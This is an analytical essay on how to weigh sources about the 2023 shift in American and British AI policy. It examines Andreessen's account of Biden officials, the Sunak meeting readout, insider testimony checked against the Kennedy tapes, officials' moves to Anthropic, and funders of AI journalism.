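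His explanation for the endorsement has also varied. In July he called a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains "the final straw". In November he told Rogan that after a meeting like that, you "go endorse Donald Trump". Bloomberg Law's *Marc Andreessen Bet Big on Trump to Ward Off Tech’s Detractors* (2025) reports him as saying that his shift crystallised after Biden snubbed him at the White House. All three may have contributed, but the AI meetings seem to have become more important to him after the election than they were in July.

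Andreessen gained from the story in several ways. His firm had invested in AI companies, including xAI and Mistral, that such a plan could have shut out, and he had published a manifesto against AI regulation in June 2023. The Free Press' page for the December interview, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, notes that he gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump political groups and, to its credit, that he and his wife were early investors in the outlet. By then he was helping to interview candidates for Trump's administration. CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* mentions that he has since joined the president's council of science advisers. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026), citing unnamed current and former aides, describes his firm as regularly the first outside call for senior White House officials considering moves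 on AI.

None of this suggests that he invented the meetings. Axios (2024) reported on 20 May that the firm was stepping up its visits to lawmakers, and in July the partners named three senior officials they had met: chief of staff Jeff Zients, national security adviser Jake Sullivan and commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. They did not say which of the three, if any, had talked about physics or startups.

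Weiss put Andreessen's account to Sam Altman on the same podcast soon afterwards. "I don’t think it’s true, I don’t know what he’s referencing," Altman replied, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said he had been in a room with the administration and other companies but had never heard anything like a plan to let only a few firms build AI. He was describing his own meetings, so he could not rule out that officials had told Andreessen this in others. His answer is still some evidence against the account, because OpenAI would have been an obvious member of any protected group, and officials would at some point have had to tell it about the plan.

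Altman had his own reasons to deny the story. Smaller companies already accused OpenAI of wanting rules that would keep them out, and agreeing with Andreessen would have made him look like a beneficiary of the plot. In the same answer, he doubted that the Biden team was competent enough for such a scheme, so he was not protecting it. But he risked little by criticizing the team, because Trump was about to take office and Altman had already confirmed a $1 million donation to the inaugural fund.

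On the government's side, Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, spoke on the record on 9 December 2024, about two weeks after the Rogan interview. According to the event transcript, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he said the administration had tried to take "a light touch on AI" and had imposed no regulation. He also said the government had "very little control over what companies put out" and called it a wonderful thing that private industry was leading. These remarks are about policy, so they don't establish what a colleague may have said in a meeting seven months earlier. Buchanan was also defending his record to a successor administration that had promised to repeal the executive order.

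In the transcript, Buchanan agreed that AI was on a par with nuclear weapons and space, and recalled that military funding of earlier technologies had given the government "the capacity to shape the technology". This part of the transcript makes the physics story more believable, because people who thought in these terms could easily have mentioned classified physics when an investor told them that nobody can restrict mathematics.

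The alleged plan for a cartel fits the public record less well. In January 2024 the White House published a readout, or official summary, of a private meeting on competition in AI (White House, 2024). Staff from the National Security Council, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had heard from outside critics of monopoly, and the administration committed itself to promoting competition. Governments do sometimes make private plans that they publicly deny, but anyone who wanted a cartel would have had to hide it from the competition authorities or overrule them.

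We think an official most likely said that the government had classified physics before and could do it again. Officials probably also predicted a market with very few leading developers, and they may have advised Andreessen not to invest in those developers' competitors. He could have heard the prediction as a threat, or a blunt official may have meant it as one.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, revived the story on 1 March 2026. He replied "True" to a clip of the Weiss interview and added, as part of a wider accusation against Anthropic, that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for the company. MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy site, reported that the post had nearly 60 million views. Two days earlier, Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over its military use. The story made Anthropic, by then an opponent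 of the government, look like the successor to an earlier scheme to control AI.

Sacks did not explain how he knew. His "True" would be new evidence if he had seen papers from the Biden years, but it adds nothing if he was relying on Andreessen. The advocacy site's article goes further than either man. It prints Andreessen's paraphrase in quotation marks as the words of Biden officials, omits his caveat, and then refers to the officials behind the "aggressive agenda" as if their existence were established.

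Andreessen could do much to settle the matter by naming the official. Notes that either side wrote on the day would be better still. Visitor logs would help only with names and dates. Fortune (2024) used them to establish that Elon Musk had entered the West Wing on 13 September 2023, but had to rely on a White House official for what he discussed there. Researchers can already request papers from Raimondo's Commerce Department under freedom-of-information law. They will generally have to wait until January 2030 for Biden's White House papers, and a former president can keep some confidential advice closed for longer.

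### The Downing Street meeting of 24 May 2023

Within hours of the London meeting, the UK Government published a readout, which it presented as a joint statement by Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The drafters mostly recorded who had said or promised what. The prime minister "made clear" that AI was the defining technology of the time, and the executives "agreed" to work with the government's new taskforce. But the drafters did not specify who raised the dangers, writing only that the prime minister and the executives "discussed the risks of the technology", from disinformation and national security "to existential threats".

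That wording leaves out who raised existential threats, how long anyone spent on them and whether anyone disagreed. It is better evidence of what the participants were willing to make public. If the statement really was joint, all four men or their staff agreed to disclose that the subject had come up.

The news agency PA sent out a report that evening. LBC's version, *Sunak and AI leaders discuss ‘existential threats’ and disinformation fears* (2023), reports that Sunak had discussed "the need for regulation to mitigate risks", including existential threats. The readout mentions regulation and existential threats in separate sentences, and it does not record the participants agreeing that regulation is needed to deal with existential threats. The Independent and the Jersey Evening Post carried the same text as LBC. A researcher who found all three might count them as separate reports of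 the conversation, but they are copies of one report, whose writer relied on the government's statement. Reuters kept closer to that statement. Its report, reprinted as Inquirer's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023), adds "according to the statement" when it describes the participants' discussion of the risks.

Silicon UK's headline, *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI*, went further and presented a topic of discussion as an admission. The same evening, Panickssery (2023) attributed the words to Sunak himself in an internet forum post, *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs*. One reader asked for firm evidence that the prime minister had used the phrase, since the executives might have done so, and another objected that the quotation marks made it look like a quotation from Sunak. A further comment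 welcomed the political narrative "finally" shifting, so at least one reader already saw the meeting as a turning point.

The word "acknowledges" also implied that the government had said nothing similar before, although ministers had raised the subject in both the 2021 strategy and the white paper. May was the first time that the prime minister and the heads of three leading laboratories jointly put their names to it.

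Objections like those on the forum rarely reach everyone who saw the original claim. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI* describes a viral 2026 story in which people mistook a senator's remark about an internal government test for news of an outside attack. An editor at NewsGuard, which rates news sites, told the outlet that clarifications typically spread less widely than the false claims they correct.

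TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025), published twenty months after the meeting, includes Sunak, the speaker whom the readout left out. It also reports that he persuaded each executive to give the government access to new models before release so that the taskforce could test them. The readout contains neither this promise nor the invitation to the summit.

Perrigo credits the two unnamed people only in the sentence about why the executives had signed a declaration on extinction. The accounts of the invitation and the promise of access may come from the same two people or from someone else. "With knowledge of the meeting" can describe someone who attended or someone who heard about it afterwards. Sunak and his officials met the three executives and some of their advisers. An official would have liked the story that the prime minister took the initiative and won concessions.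 A company adviser might have liked it too, because it counters the charge that the laboratories had prompted ministers' interest in the subject. Since the same version suited both sides, agreement between two sources would be weaker evidence than usual, even if one came from each side.

Later events support parts of the account. Sunak announced the summit two weeks after the meeting, and on 12 June he said in a speech at London Tech Week that the three companies had committed to give early or priority access to their models for research and safety. The companies therefore did make the promises, but it is less certain that Sunak won them at the meeting, because officials may have negotiated them beforehand and left the executives to confirm them in person. If the government planned to announce the summit and the commitments in June, it also had a good reason to leave them out of a statement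 in May.

Perrigo opens a history of Britain's testing institute with this scene, which works well because the prime minister confronts the industry, and a summit and a testing programme follow. The headlines of May 2023 don't establish that Sunak raised the subject, because they go back to one sentence with no named speaker. That sentence would fit equally well if Hassabis had raised it, or if everyone had expected it to come up. The evidence that Sunak raised it comes from Perrigo's sources, and the date of the extinction statement counts against their account.

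British officials normally prepare a briefing before a prime minister's meeting and write a note afterwards. The note could show who first mentioned existential threats. The briefing may be more valuable to a historian, because if it advised Sunak to raise the subject, someone in government had decided it mattered before the executives arrived.

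## Officials and laboratory staff who describe their own decisions

Until the briefing and the note from Downing Street become public, the people who were present are the best source for what happened. Several officials and executives involved in the 2023 turn in AI policy have described their own decisions publicly by name, so readers at least know whose interests might have shaped each account.

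Participants can report details that rarely appear in published documents. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, gave some examples in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late-2025 interview about American limits on chip exports to China. He said the government could have banned nearly all sales of chip-making equipment to China through American rules that bind foreign firms, but negotiated with the Dutch and the Japanese instead. He named the small group that had argued for chip controls since 2021: Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan, Tantum Collins and himself. He said they had believed that progress in AI would depend on computing power, and admitted that they couldn't prove it at the time.

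Participants' accounts of their own decisions tend to go wrong in four ways, and an honest person can do all four without noticing. Hindsight makes an early guess look like knowledge. Participants claim credit, usually by presenting their own meeting or memo as the one that mattered. They avoid blame, often by saying that circumstances forced the choice. They also fit the story to their current job, which may reward a different emphasis from the job they held at the time.

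### A memoir checked against recordings

Historians can seldom compare an insider's account with a recording of the same meetings. The best-known exception is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when President John F. Kennedy secretly taped discussions about the Soviet missiles with his advisers, including his brother Robert, the attorney general. Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969, a year after his death, presents him as a leading opponent of an attack.

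In the early 1980s Sheldon Stern, then the historian at the Kennedy Library, became the first person outside the group of advisers to hear the tapes. He had assumed that Robert Kennedy's memoir was basically reliable. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, published by History News Network, he compares its claims with the recordings. Kennedy wrote that he had supported a naval blockade, but on the tapes he kept pressing for an invasion and later revived the idea of bombing. His last recorded words are "I'd like to take Cuba back. That would be nice." He also wrote that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, often could not attend, but Rusk was at 19 of the 20 recorded meetings.

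Kennedy's widow gave the historian Arthur Schlesinger special access to Kennedy's private papers, but this did not help him correct the memoir. He found a remark in them from the first day of the crisis that bombing would "kill an awful lot of people", and in 1978 he quoted it as proof that Kennedy had opposed military action from the start. The tape shows that Kennedy said this while arguing that bombing was too weak a response and that the United States should invade. Schlesinger had no way of knowing the context, but his evidence came from Kennedy's own files, so it was not an independent check on Kennedy's account.

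Robert Kennedy's sincerity is harder to judge. Stern suspects that he used the tapes selectively to improve his place in history. Some of the distortion served another purpose, which was to hide the administration's secret agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey. Stern's evidence for the personal motive is partly an anecdote. In this account, an aide who had read a draft in 1964 objected that John Kennedy had been president during the crisis, and Robert answered, "He's not running, and I am." Stern got the story from another former member of the White House staff in 2011, some 47 years later, and he mentions a second version with a different reply. Stern's own work gives readers reason to distrust late insider testimony of this kind.

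The scholar Hayes, whose views another History News Network article attacks, interprets the tapes more charitably and thinks Kennedy saw it as his role to press for every alternative. That might explain why Kennedy argued for an invasion, but not why he left that argument out of the book.

Recordings also have limits. Stern (2000), reviewing *The Kennedy Tapes*, a volume of transcripts, complained of the tapes' poor technical quality, which means transcribers can mishear them. The tapes also leave out whatever people said in corridors, and the president knew he was being recorded. Even so, they changed historians' view of Robert Kennedy, who had been taken for the chief dove until the tapes became public in the late 1990s, about three decades after his memoir. The publisher of Stern's *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory* advertises it as proof that the other advisers' memoirs cannot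 be trusted either.

Nobody has released a recording of the 2023 meetings, so the closest substitute is to compare what participants say now with what they wrote before they knew the outcome.

### Buchanan's explanation of American policy

Buchanan gave his fullest public defence of the Biden administration's approach on 4 March 2025, about six weeks after leaving office, in an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times. In his introduction, reproduced in New York Times Opinion's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, Klein says many people had been calling him to convey how soon AGI would arrive, and that Buchanan was one of those who had reached out. Klein said he invited Buchanan because Buchanan had been at the centre of policy in the White House and was "not connected to an A.I. lab".

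Buchanan told Klein that he expected systems deserving the name AGI within a few years, probably during Trump's term. The reasoning he described was open to anyone, though the episode's title hints at secret knowledge. He said officials could look at a transformative technology and "draw the lines on the graph". In the ChinaTalk interview, he said he had been persuaded by a 2020 paper on scaling laws and by OpenAI's GPT-3, released that May. The paper showed that language models improve predictably as developers add computing power, and GPT-3 seemed to confirm it.

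Klein asked why the government had sought little more than safety data from companies if the most important technology in history was two or three years away. Buchanan replied that the technology was "not going to arrive during our time in office", and that he and his colleagues had prepared for decisions their successors would have to make. He also called for humility, saying that officials should understand what they are doing before they act, and could believe that AGI was close without having a "14-point plan" for 2027. He made exceptions for chip controls, which he thought would be useful whatever happened, and for new institutions such as the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department.

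The remark about timing is the weakest part of this defence. By March 2025 Biden had left office, so Buchanan knew that AGI had not arrived during Biden's presidency. Only documents from the time can show whether officials were confident that it would not arrive when they were drafting the executive order in the autumn of 2023 and might have had five more years in power. The explanation also makes the hardest decisions the responsibility of a successor from the other party.

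His admission that there was no detailed plan is more believable because it doesn't help his reputation. It also fits badly with Andreessen's claim that officials had already decided by the spring of 2024 which companies would be allowed to exist.

Hindsight is easier to see in the ChinaTalk interview, where Buchanan said that many of the hypotheses he had brought to the White House in 2021 "have come true" and that he was proud to have acted before the whole world woke up. The dates support the second claim, since the chip controls came out in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. He had also argued in Foreign Affairs in the summer of 2020 that Washington should worry less about data and more about computing power. That article, published five years before the interview, is much better evidence of what he predicted than his later recollection.

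He was careful in places not to claim too much credit. He took none for the CHIPS Act, the law that subsidised American chip factories, and said he first became interested in AI, around 2015, just because he found it intriguing. His regrets are less revealing, because they are all about not following his own views further. He would have restricted advanced memory chips earlier and chosen a better technical threshold in 2022, and he wished the government had done "even more, even faster". He also thought that, with important exceptions, the facts had mostly mattered more than lobbying, which is the explanation one would expect from an expert whose side won.

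The people Buchanan describes were convinced that AI mattered well before ChatGPT. He did not stress this, but it may be the most useful part of his account for understanding the 2023 turn. Yet they justified the chip controls by reference to nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and he insists that the policy made sense without any belief in AGI. If he is right, ChatGPT made other people listen to a group that already thought AI was important, but this does not explain why the focus shifted from rivalry with China towards loss of control.

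### When three officials went to Anthropic

Klein's description of his guest was out of date within three months of the interview. In *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*, published by the news site Semafor on 30 May 2025, Albergotti (2025) names Buchanan as an adviser to Anthropic and says he had been working for the company "on safety and other issues". Albergotti also reports that Anthropic had hired Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, but gives no starting date for any of the three.

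Buchanan has confirmed the connection, though not when it began. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025), in the November/December issue of Foreign Affairs, states in brackets that he advises AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic, straight after citing an Anthropic figure on how much electricity AI will need. The biographical note on the opening page lists only university and White House posts. On ChinaTalk, he disclosed the work partway through, when the conversation reached a paper by Anthropic. Klein may have been entirely right on 4 March, and Buchanan may or may not have been discussing a role by then.

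Kelly left the institute on 5 February 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025), which adds that under her it had reached agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* reports that she joined Anthropic in March. The month is plausible but needs a better source, because the article is a gossip column and conflicts with Semafor about another employee, Benjamin Merkel. It places him in Biden's White House, while Albergotti lists him in Semafor among staff who had worked for Republicans. USCC's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026), an official document prepared for a congressional commission on China, shows that Chhabra was Anthropic's head of national security policy in February 2026. Semafor shows that the company had hired him by the end of May 2025.

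### What a later job can show

David Sacks treated these moves as support for Andreessen's story. MRC Free Speech America went further, quoting its own vice president, Dan Schneider, who said he now understood why Biden's administration had paid for algorithms to suppress right-leaning media. A job at Anthropic in 2025 cannot explain grants that other officials made to other people years before, but someone who has already decided that a group was corrupt can see almost anything it did as part of a corrupt deal.

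Employers often hire people because those people already agree with them. Buchanan called for a focus on computing power in 2020, before Anthropic existed. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls. The shared opinion came first, so the later payment can't have caused it. Buchanan, who had entered the White House on loan from Georgetown University, told the newspaper that in government he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

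Buchanan was advising Anthropic when he told ChinaTalk that the strongest technical signal of 2020 had come from Dario Amodei and the team that later founded the company, and this role may have influenced his account. The scaling-laws paper was important, and many people unconnected with Anthropic would say the same. But a historian who wants to know how much weight Buchanan gave it in 2020 should look at what he cited then.

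In December 2024, while still in office, Buchanan praised the government's light touch. In *The AI Grand Bargain*, he and Collins credit that approach with past success but argue that it is reaching its limits. They ask the government to help companies with electricity, foreign talent and protection from spies, all of which would benefit Anthropic. But at least part of this programme is older than Buchanan's advisory work, since Biden signed an order to speed up power for data centres in his last days in office. Buchanan and Collins also call for strict security standards for firms that work closely with national security agencies. An interview from 19 June 2024 provides a further check (transcript in Washington AI Network, 2024). Buchanan gave it while he still had to speak for the administration, before the election and before he had a record to sum up.

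Kelly's case raises a more serious question because her institute negotiated a testing agreement with Anthropic, which later hired her. It would matter a great deal if she had been discussing a job with the company during those negotiations, but nothing published suggests that she was, and OpenAI signed an agreement too. Senior American officials must notify their ethics office within three business days of starting to negotiate for a private job, so any such notices from the three officials would be better evidence of when job talks began than the dates on which they started work.

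Critics chose their three well-known examples because all three ended up at one company, so it also helps to count the people who went elsewhere. Pirate Wires, a technology publication with little sympathy for Biden's approach, traced 35 former members of his staff who had worked on AI policy. Most of the leading ones had gone to universities and think tanks, and some to industry.

The hires aggravated Trump officials who worked on AI, according to The Information, which cites two unnamed people. A company that simply wanted influence in 2025 would have recruited Republicans. This counts against the idea that Anthropic made the hires to gain access, but doesn't rule out the charge that it was rewarding past help.

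Klein looked for obligations to the laboratories but overlooked Buchanan's stake in his own record. Buchanan may have owed nothing to any laboratory, but on 4 March 2025 he was already defending four years of his own work.

### Hogarth, Clifford and Sunak

Some British participants published their views before they took office. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies including Anthropic, wrote an essay in the Financial Times in which he warned of a race towards "God-like AI" and asked governments to step in. Two months later Sunak put him in charge of the taskforce, and Hogarth agreed to sell his stakes in companies that built such models. Because he wrote the essay before he had a taskforce to defend, it is good evidence of what he believed at the time. It is also evidence of the government's views, since ministers who thought extinction a fringe worry would hardly have picked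 someone who had just written about it in a national newspaper. His later reports on the taskforce's progress need more caution, because he was describing an organisation he ran.

Even a statement made at the time can be misreported, as happened to Matt Clifford, an investor in start-ups who helped to prepare the Bletchley summit. In June 2023 he told a television interviewer that within about two years AI might be able to help people carry out attacks that would kill many people, though not everyone. Newspapers reported this as a warning that there were two years to save the world, and he objected. Clifford later wrote the next government's plan for AI, published in January 2025, which was mainly about growth and public services. He may have changed his mind, or the new ministers may have asked him a different question. If he is interviewed about 2023 now, his work on the later plan may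 affect his account.

Sunak left office in July 2024 and took a post with the bank Goldman Sachs a year later. In October 2025 he became a part-time adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, and said his pay would go to a charity he had founded with his wife. Soon after the summit, Gill, of the Institute for Government, had mentioned speculation about Sunak taking a job in Silicon Valley.

The appointments are weak evidence that Sunak held the summit to get them, since former prime ministers commonly receive such offers and these came almost two years later. They matter more for what he says about the summit from now on, because they give him a reason to remember the laboratories as cooperative. This reason doesn't apply to anything he said about it before October 2025.

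### Suleyman's audiences

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, attributes the earlier neglect of AI's dangers to "pessimism aversion", a tendency to look away from frightening possibilities. In *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar and published in September 2023, he recalls showing slides about these dangers to about a dozen leading technology founders and executives, some years after DeepMind began. They were unmoved. He also describes a private seminar where the audience squirmed and then looked for reasons not to believe a speaker's warning that cheap DNA synthesisers could let one person kill a vast number of people.

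Both scenes are plausible, but he doesn't say who was there, so nobody else can give their version. His slides dealt with privacy, misinformation, cyberweapons and lost jobs, which makes the first scene poor evidence that powerful people had heard about extinction and ignored it. The seminar is more relevant, though it concerned biology and he does not present it as a meeting of ministers. His diagnosis hardly allows that listeners might have understood the argument and thought it weak, as the House of Lords committee apparently did in 2018. It also suits him, because he was running Inflection AI, a company that built large models, when the book came out, and he appears in the story as the insider who had given warning.

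### What changes when someone leaves

People who leave a laboratory can often speak more freely, but leaving gives them no new knowledge. Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023, about three weeks before the Downing Street meeting. When a newspaper report seemed to suggest that he had left in order to criticise the company, he replied that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, and that Google had behaved very responsibly. His departure gave him no special knowledge of what governments were thinking.

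Leaving can also cost money. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he believed that refusing would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares. Kokotajlo was probably sincere, since he expected to lose so much for the right to speak, but that doesn't make his forecasts accurate. He went on to found a group that publishes predictions about AI, so he now has a professional stake in whether the technology advances as fast as he said it would.

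## Advocates and funders who write the history or pay for it

Some histories of AI policy come from people who held no post in government or at a laboratory but had long argued that governments should do more. Ritchie and colleagues wrote one such history, a chapter on British AI regulation, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that began at Oxford University. The history in the first half of the chapter helps make the case for the new regulator they propose in the second half.

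### A history from the Centre for the Governance of AI

Ritchie and colleagues attribute the early neglect of catastrophic risk mainly to officials' other concerns. In their account, legislators before 2019 worried about biased algorithms, social media and data protection, while a separate AI safety movement worried about future systems. Brexit then gave ministers a reason to advertise light regulation, which Theresa May's government called "agile" and Boris Johnson's called "pro-innovation".

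This is plausible, but it describes the neglect more than it explains it, because it leaves open why ministers ranked this risk so low. In 2019, for example, Johnson, then prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future". Ritchie and colleagues quote the speech and remark that it did not immediately lead to policy. Johnson had evidently heard of the danger, so a full explanation would have to include why he then did little about it.

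For 2023, they call ChatGPT a "watershed moment" and also mention the two open letters, pressure in Parliament, Rishi Sunak's Silicon Valley connections and his meeting with the laboratory heads. They don't try to rank these causes, and their order of presentation can mislead. Before describing the summit, they quote Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the 2018 House of Lords committee, dismissing the government's white paper as "toothless exhortation", as if his speech were part of the build-up. But according to their own reference, he gave the speech on 24 July 2023, more than six weeks after Sunak had announced the summit. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, cited the pause letter in the Commons on 17 April, early enough to have mattered.

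The chapter relies mostly on white papers, speeches, parliamentary debates and press articles, and cites no interviews of its own, so readers can check most of it. The Downing Street meeting of May 2023 is an exception. Ritchie and colleagues write that the three executives argued there that Britain could lead an international summit, citing only a 2024 Politico article. The chapter therefore repeats Politico's account of where the summit idea came from and adds no new testimony to that of TIME's sources or Sebastian Mallaby.

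The history mentions its authors' own centre only once, as joint organiser of a conference with Britain's AI Safety Institute in November 2024. It includes no statement about funding or conflicts of interest and does not mention that people moved from the centre into government. One of them, Jade Leung, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation with Markus Anderljung, became the institute's chief technology officer.

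The centre's influence on the debate is also hard to see from the text alone. Ritchie and colleagues write that "others debated" what to require of frontier developers, but Anderljung co-wrote both papers they cite for this. They later report that some British think tanks wanted faster action in 2024, and their only example is an article whose first author, Jess Whittlestone, had also worked on the frontier paper. All the names are in the reference list, and they also cite several people with no obvious tie to the centre. But a reader who skips the references will think the debate was wider than some of these citations show.

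They answer critics of the frontier idea by saying it proved useful enough to catch on. That doesn't address Jeremy Howard's objection about centralised power, because if he is right, the largest developers would have had a good reason to like the idea.

An author who wanted credit for the centre would have mentioned it more often. Academic modesty may explain saying so little about it, but doing so also helps the argument, since a proposal for a regulator sounds more disinterested when it comes from an observer. The chapter is therefore poor evidence of how much the centre influenced policy.

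The link between the history and the recommendations is clearest in the chapter's abstract, which presents the lack of rules on frontier development as a "gap" that the Labour government promised to fill but has not. Framing the history this way makes a regulator seem the natural next step. The chapter calls the AI Safety Institute an "excellent foundation" for such a regulator. Its most vivid evidence of the institute's quality is praise from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. The quotation comes from the same Politico article.

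They also write that "nobody disputed" that the Bletchley summit had begun a process of building consensus, then report that China did not sign the declaration at the next summit, in Seoul. They note that China did sign in Paris in February 2025 but leave out that Britain and the United States refused to, an awkward omission from a history of British leadership.

The recommendations are more restrained than one might expect from advocates. Ritchie and colleagues think restricting access to AI tools for biology would face serious hurdles, and suggest that governments start with risk assessments and voluntary guidelines. They also concede that companies might leave a market as small as Britain's if the rules required much more than they already do.

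Most of the chapter covers what British governments published and when, and readers can rely on it for that. Its explanation of why Sunak changed course is an informed guess. To show that the frontier idea influenced him, a historian would need internal government papers written before the taskforce put "frontier" in its name.

### How funders describe their influence

Open Philanthropy has been one of the centre's main funders. It publishes brief reasons for many of its grants, which give historians useful but incomplete evidence. For example, after an earlier grant in April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave $2.5 million to RAND, an American research organisation, for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend as he saw fit. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that Matheny's earlier work, including in the White House, had impressed them, and that RAND could use the money "to great impact". Matheny spent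 it on training in technology policy and a fund for research that policymakers need.

A note like this shows that the funder was backing a person it trusted and hoped to improve government decisions. It doesn't specify which decisions or define success, so nobody can use it to check whether the grant worked. Matheny's discretion also makes it harder to hold the funder responsible for any particular result, although a funder can influence what happens by choosing someone whose judgement it shares.

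When staff look back on their grants years later, they already know which ones became famous. Their donors and boards also want evidence that the money changed something, but journalists and politicians may treat the same evidence as proof of improper influence. An organisation can therefore have a reason to exaggerate its effect in one document and play it down in another.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that trains reporters and pays for them to work in established newsrooms, has to satisfy both donors and critics. In appeals to donors, it has said that it supported more than 50 journalists, that it placed 42% of former fellows in jobs at leading outlets, and that the New York Times and the Financial Times cited its publication Transformer. When critics ask about influence, it stresses that it never tells anyone what to write. Both claims can be true, since a donor can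 pay for more reporting on a subject without dictating any of it. But donors who care about the subject may consider the additional reporting a success even if they never speak to an editor.

A grant database, Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, includes short public reviews by other observers and by donors, some of whom explain why they like Tarbell. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who recommended a $10,000 donation, wrote that Tarbell's reporters had interviewed him and were better prepared, more accurate and often more critical than their senior colleagues. He added that he wasn't saying they shared his opinions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought that Tarbell also sponsored "article placement", at what seemed a reasonable price. Tarbell would call these reporting grants, and Mowshowitz sounded unsure of the details, but he evaluated them as someone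 who wanted the articles to exist would. The database lists several small donations under "Advocacy", a label Tarbell would presumably reject.

Open Philanthropy seems to have felt the public pressure more strongly after 2023. Tani (2025), in the Semafor article *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reports that a series of critical Politico stories, including the one on the Horizon fellowships, had bothered the organisation. It hired more people with experience in political communications and renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It said it changed its name because it increasingly works with other donors. If so, it now has more reason both to advertise results and to play them down.

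A statement against interest, one that harms the source's own cause, is stronger evidence than either kind of publicity. A funder would be believable if it told its donors that a well-known grant had achieved nothing, or told a hostile reporter that its money had changed a law. Claims that help the source's cause need support from someone else's documents.

### OpenAI's complaint about an NBC News story

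In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and the institute helps fund Tarbell.

According to Tani, OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting. NBC then added a note to the article disclosing the connection, without announcing the change. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor, so the complaint is public only through Tani's account.

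Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Semafor that the center keeps "a strict firewall between our funding and our fellows' editorial output" and never directs coverage, assignments or angles. He accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. Naina Bajekal, a spokesperson for Coefficient Giving and a former executive editor of TIME, said the organization had no involvement in coverage decisions. She could speak with authority about Coefficient's own conduct, but she was trusting other people when she added that it had "every reason to believe" the newsrooms kept to their standards.

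The newsrooms were less forthcoming. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, told Tani that fellows answer to the newsroom's own editors, but they would not speak on the record. An unnamed media executive thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward".

Tani mentions in brackets that Semafor had itself taken on a Tarbell fellow earlier in 2025 and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. He doesn't explain why. A leading thinker on media ethics declined Tani's request for an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

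The conflict of interest was real but fairly indirect. Manifund records $150,000 from the Future of Life Institute, or about 0.6% of the $26 million that Tarbell had received by September 2026. The share was larger when the story came out, because the total was smaller, but the institute was never close to being the main donor; Coefficient Giving supplied 89%. The story's central claim also doesn't depend on trusting the fellow, since the organisations that OpenAI threatened know what it sent them. NBC still should have disclosed the link from the start, because readers might reasonably wonder why a reporter chose this story, or how sympathetically the article treats the institute, even if every fact is right.

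### Whether the money changes the coverage

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* is the most direct attempt to show that funding affects coverage. The newspaper reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. It also listed stories on chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and the energy use of data centres.

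In its review, the Examiner did not check whether fellows wrote about the listed topics more often than other technology reporters, who also covered them in 2025. Much of the list also doesn't fit the theory. Energy use and biased models are favourite subjects of critics such as Karen Hao, who think that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. The newspaper found some positive stories too, but discounted them because the same fellows also wrote negative ones, as almost any reporter on the subject would.

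Tani gives the opposite impression, that some of the fellows' stories were favourable to AI and some were critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He doesn't count them, so his account is no better as a measurement. A fair study would compare fellows with colleagues on the same beat at the same outlet, and the people classifying the articles would not know who wrote them. Even then, a difference might only show that people who already worry about AI apply for the fellowship. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one would mostly solve that problem.

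A firewall blocks a donor's instructions about particular stories, but much of a donor's effect can come earlier. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes a one-year programme in which fellows take a three-month course on AI and journalism before nine months in a newsroom. Tarbell selects the reporters and teaches them about the subject before any editor gives them an assignment. It says it chooses applicants for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not for their ideology. That may well be true, but people can honestly disagree about what counts as understanding AI.

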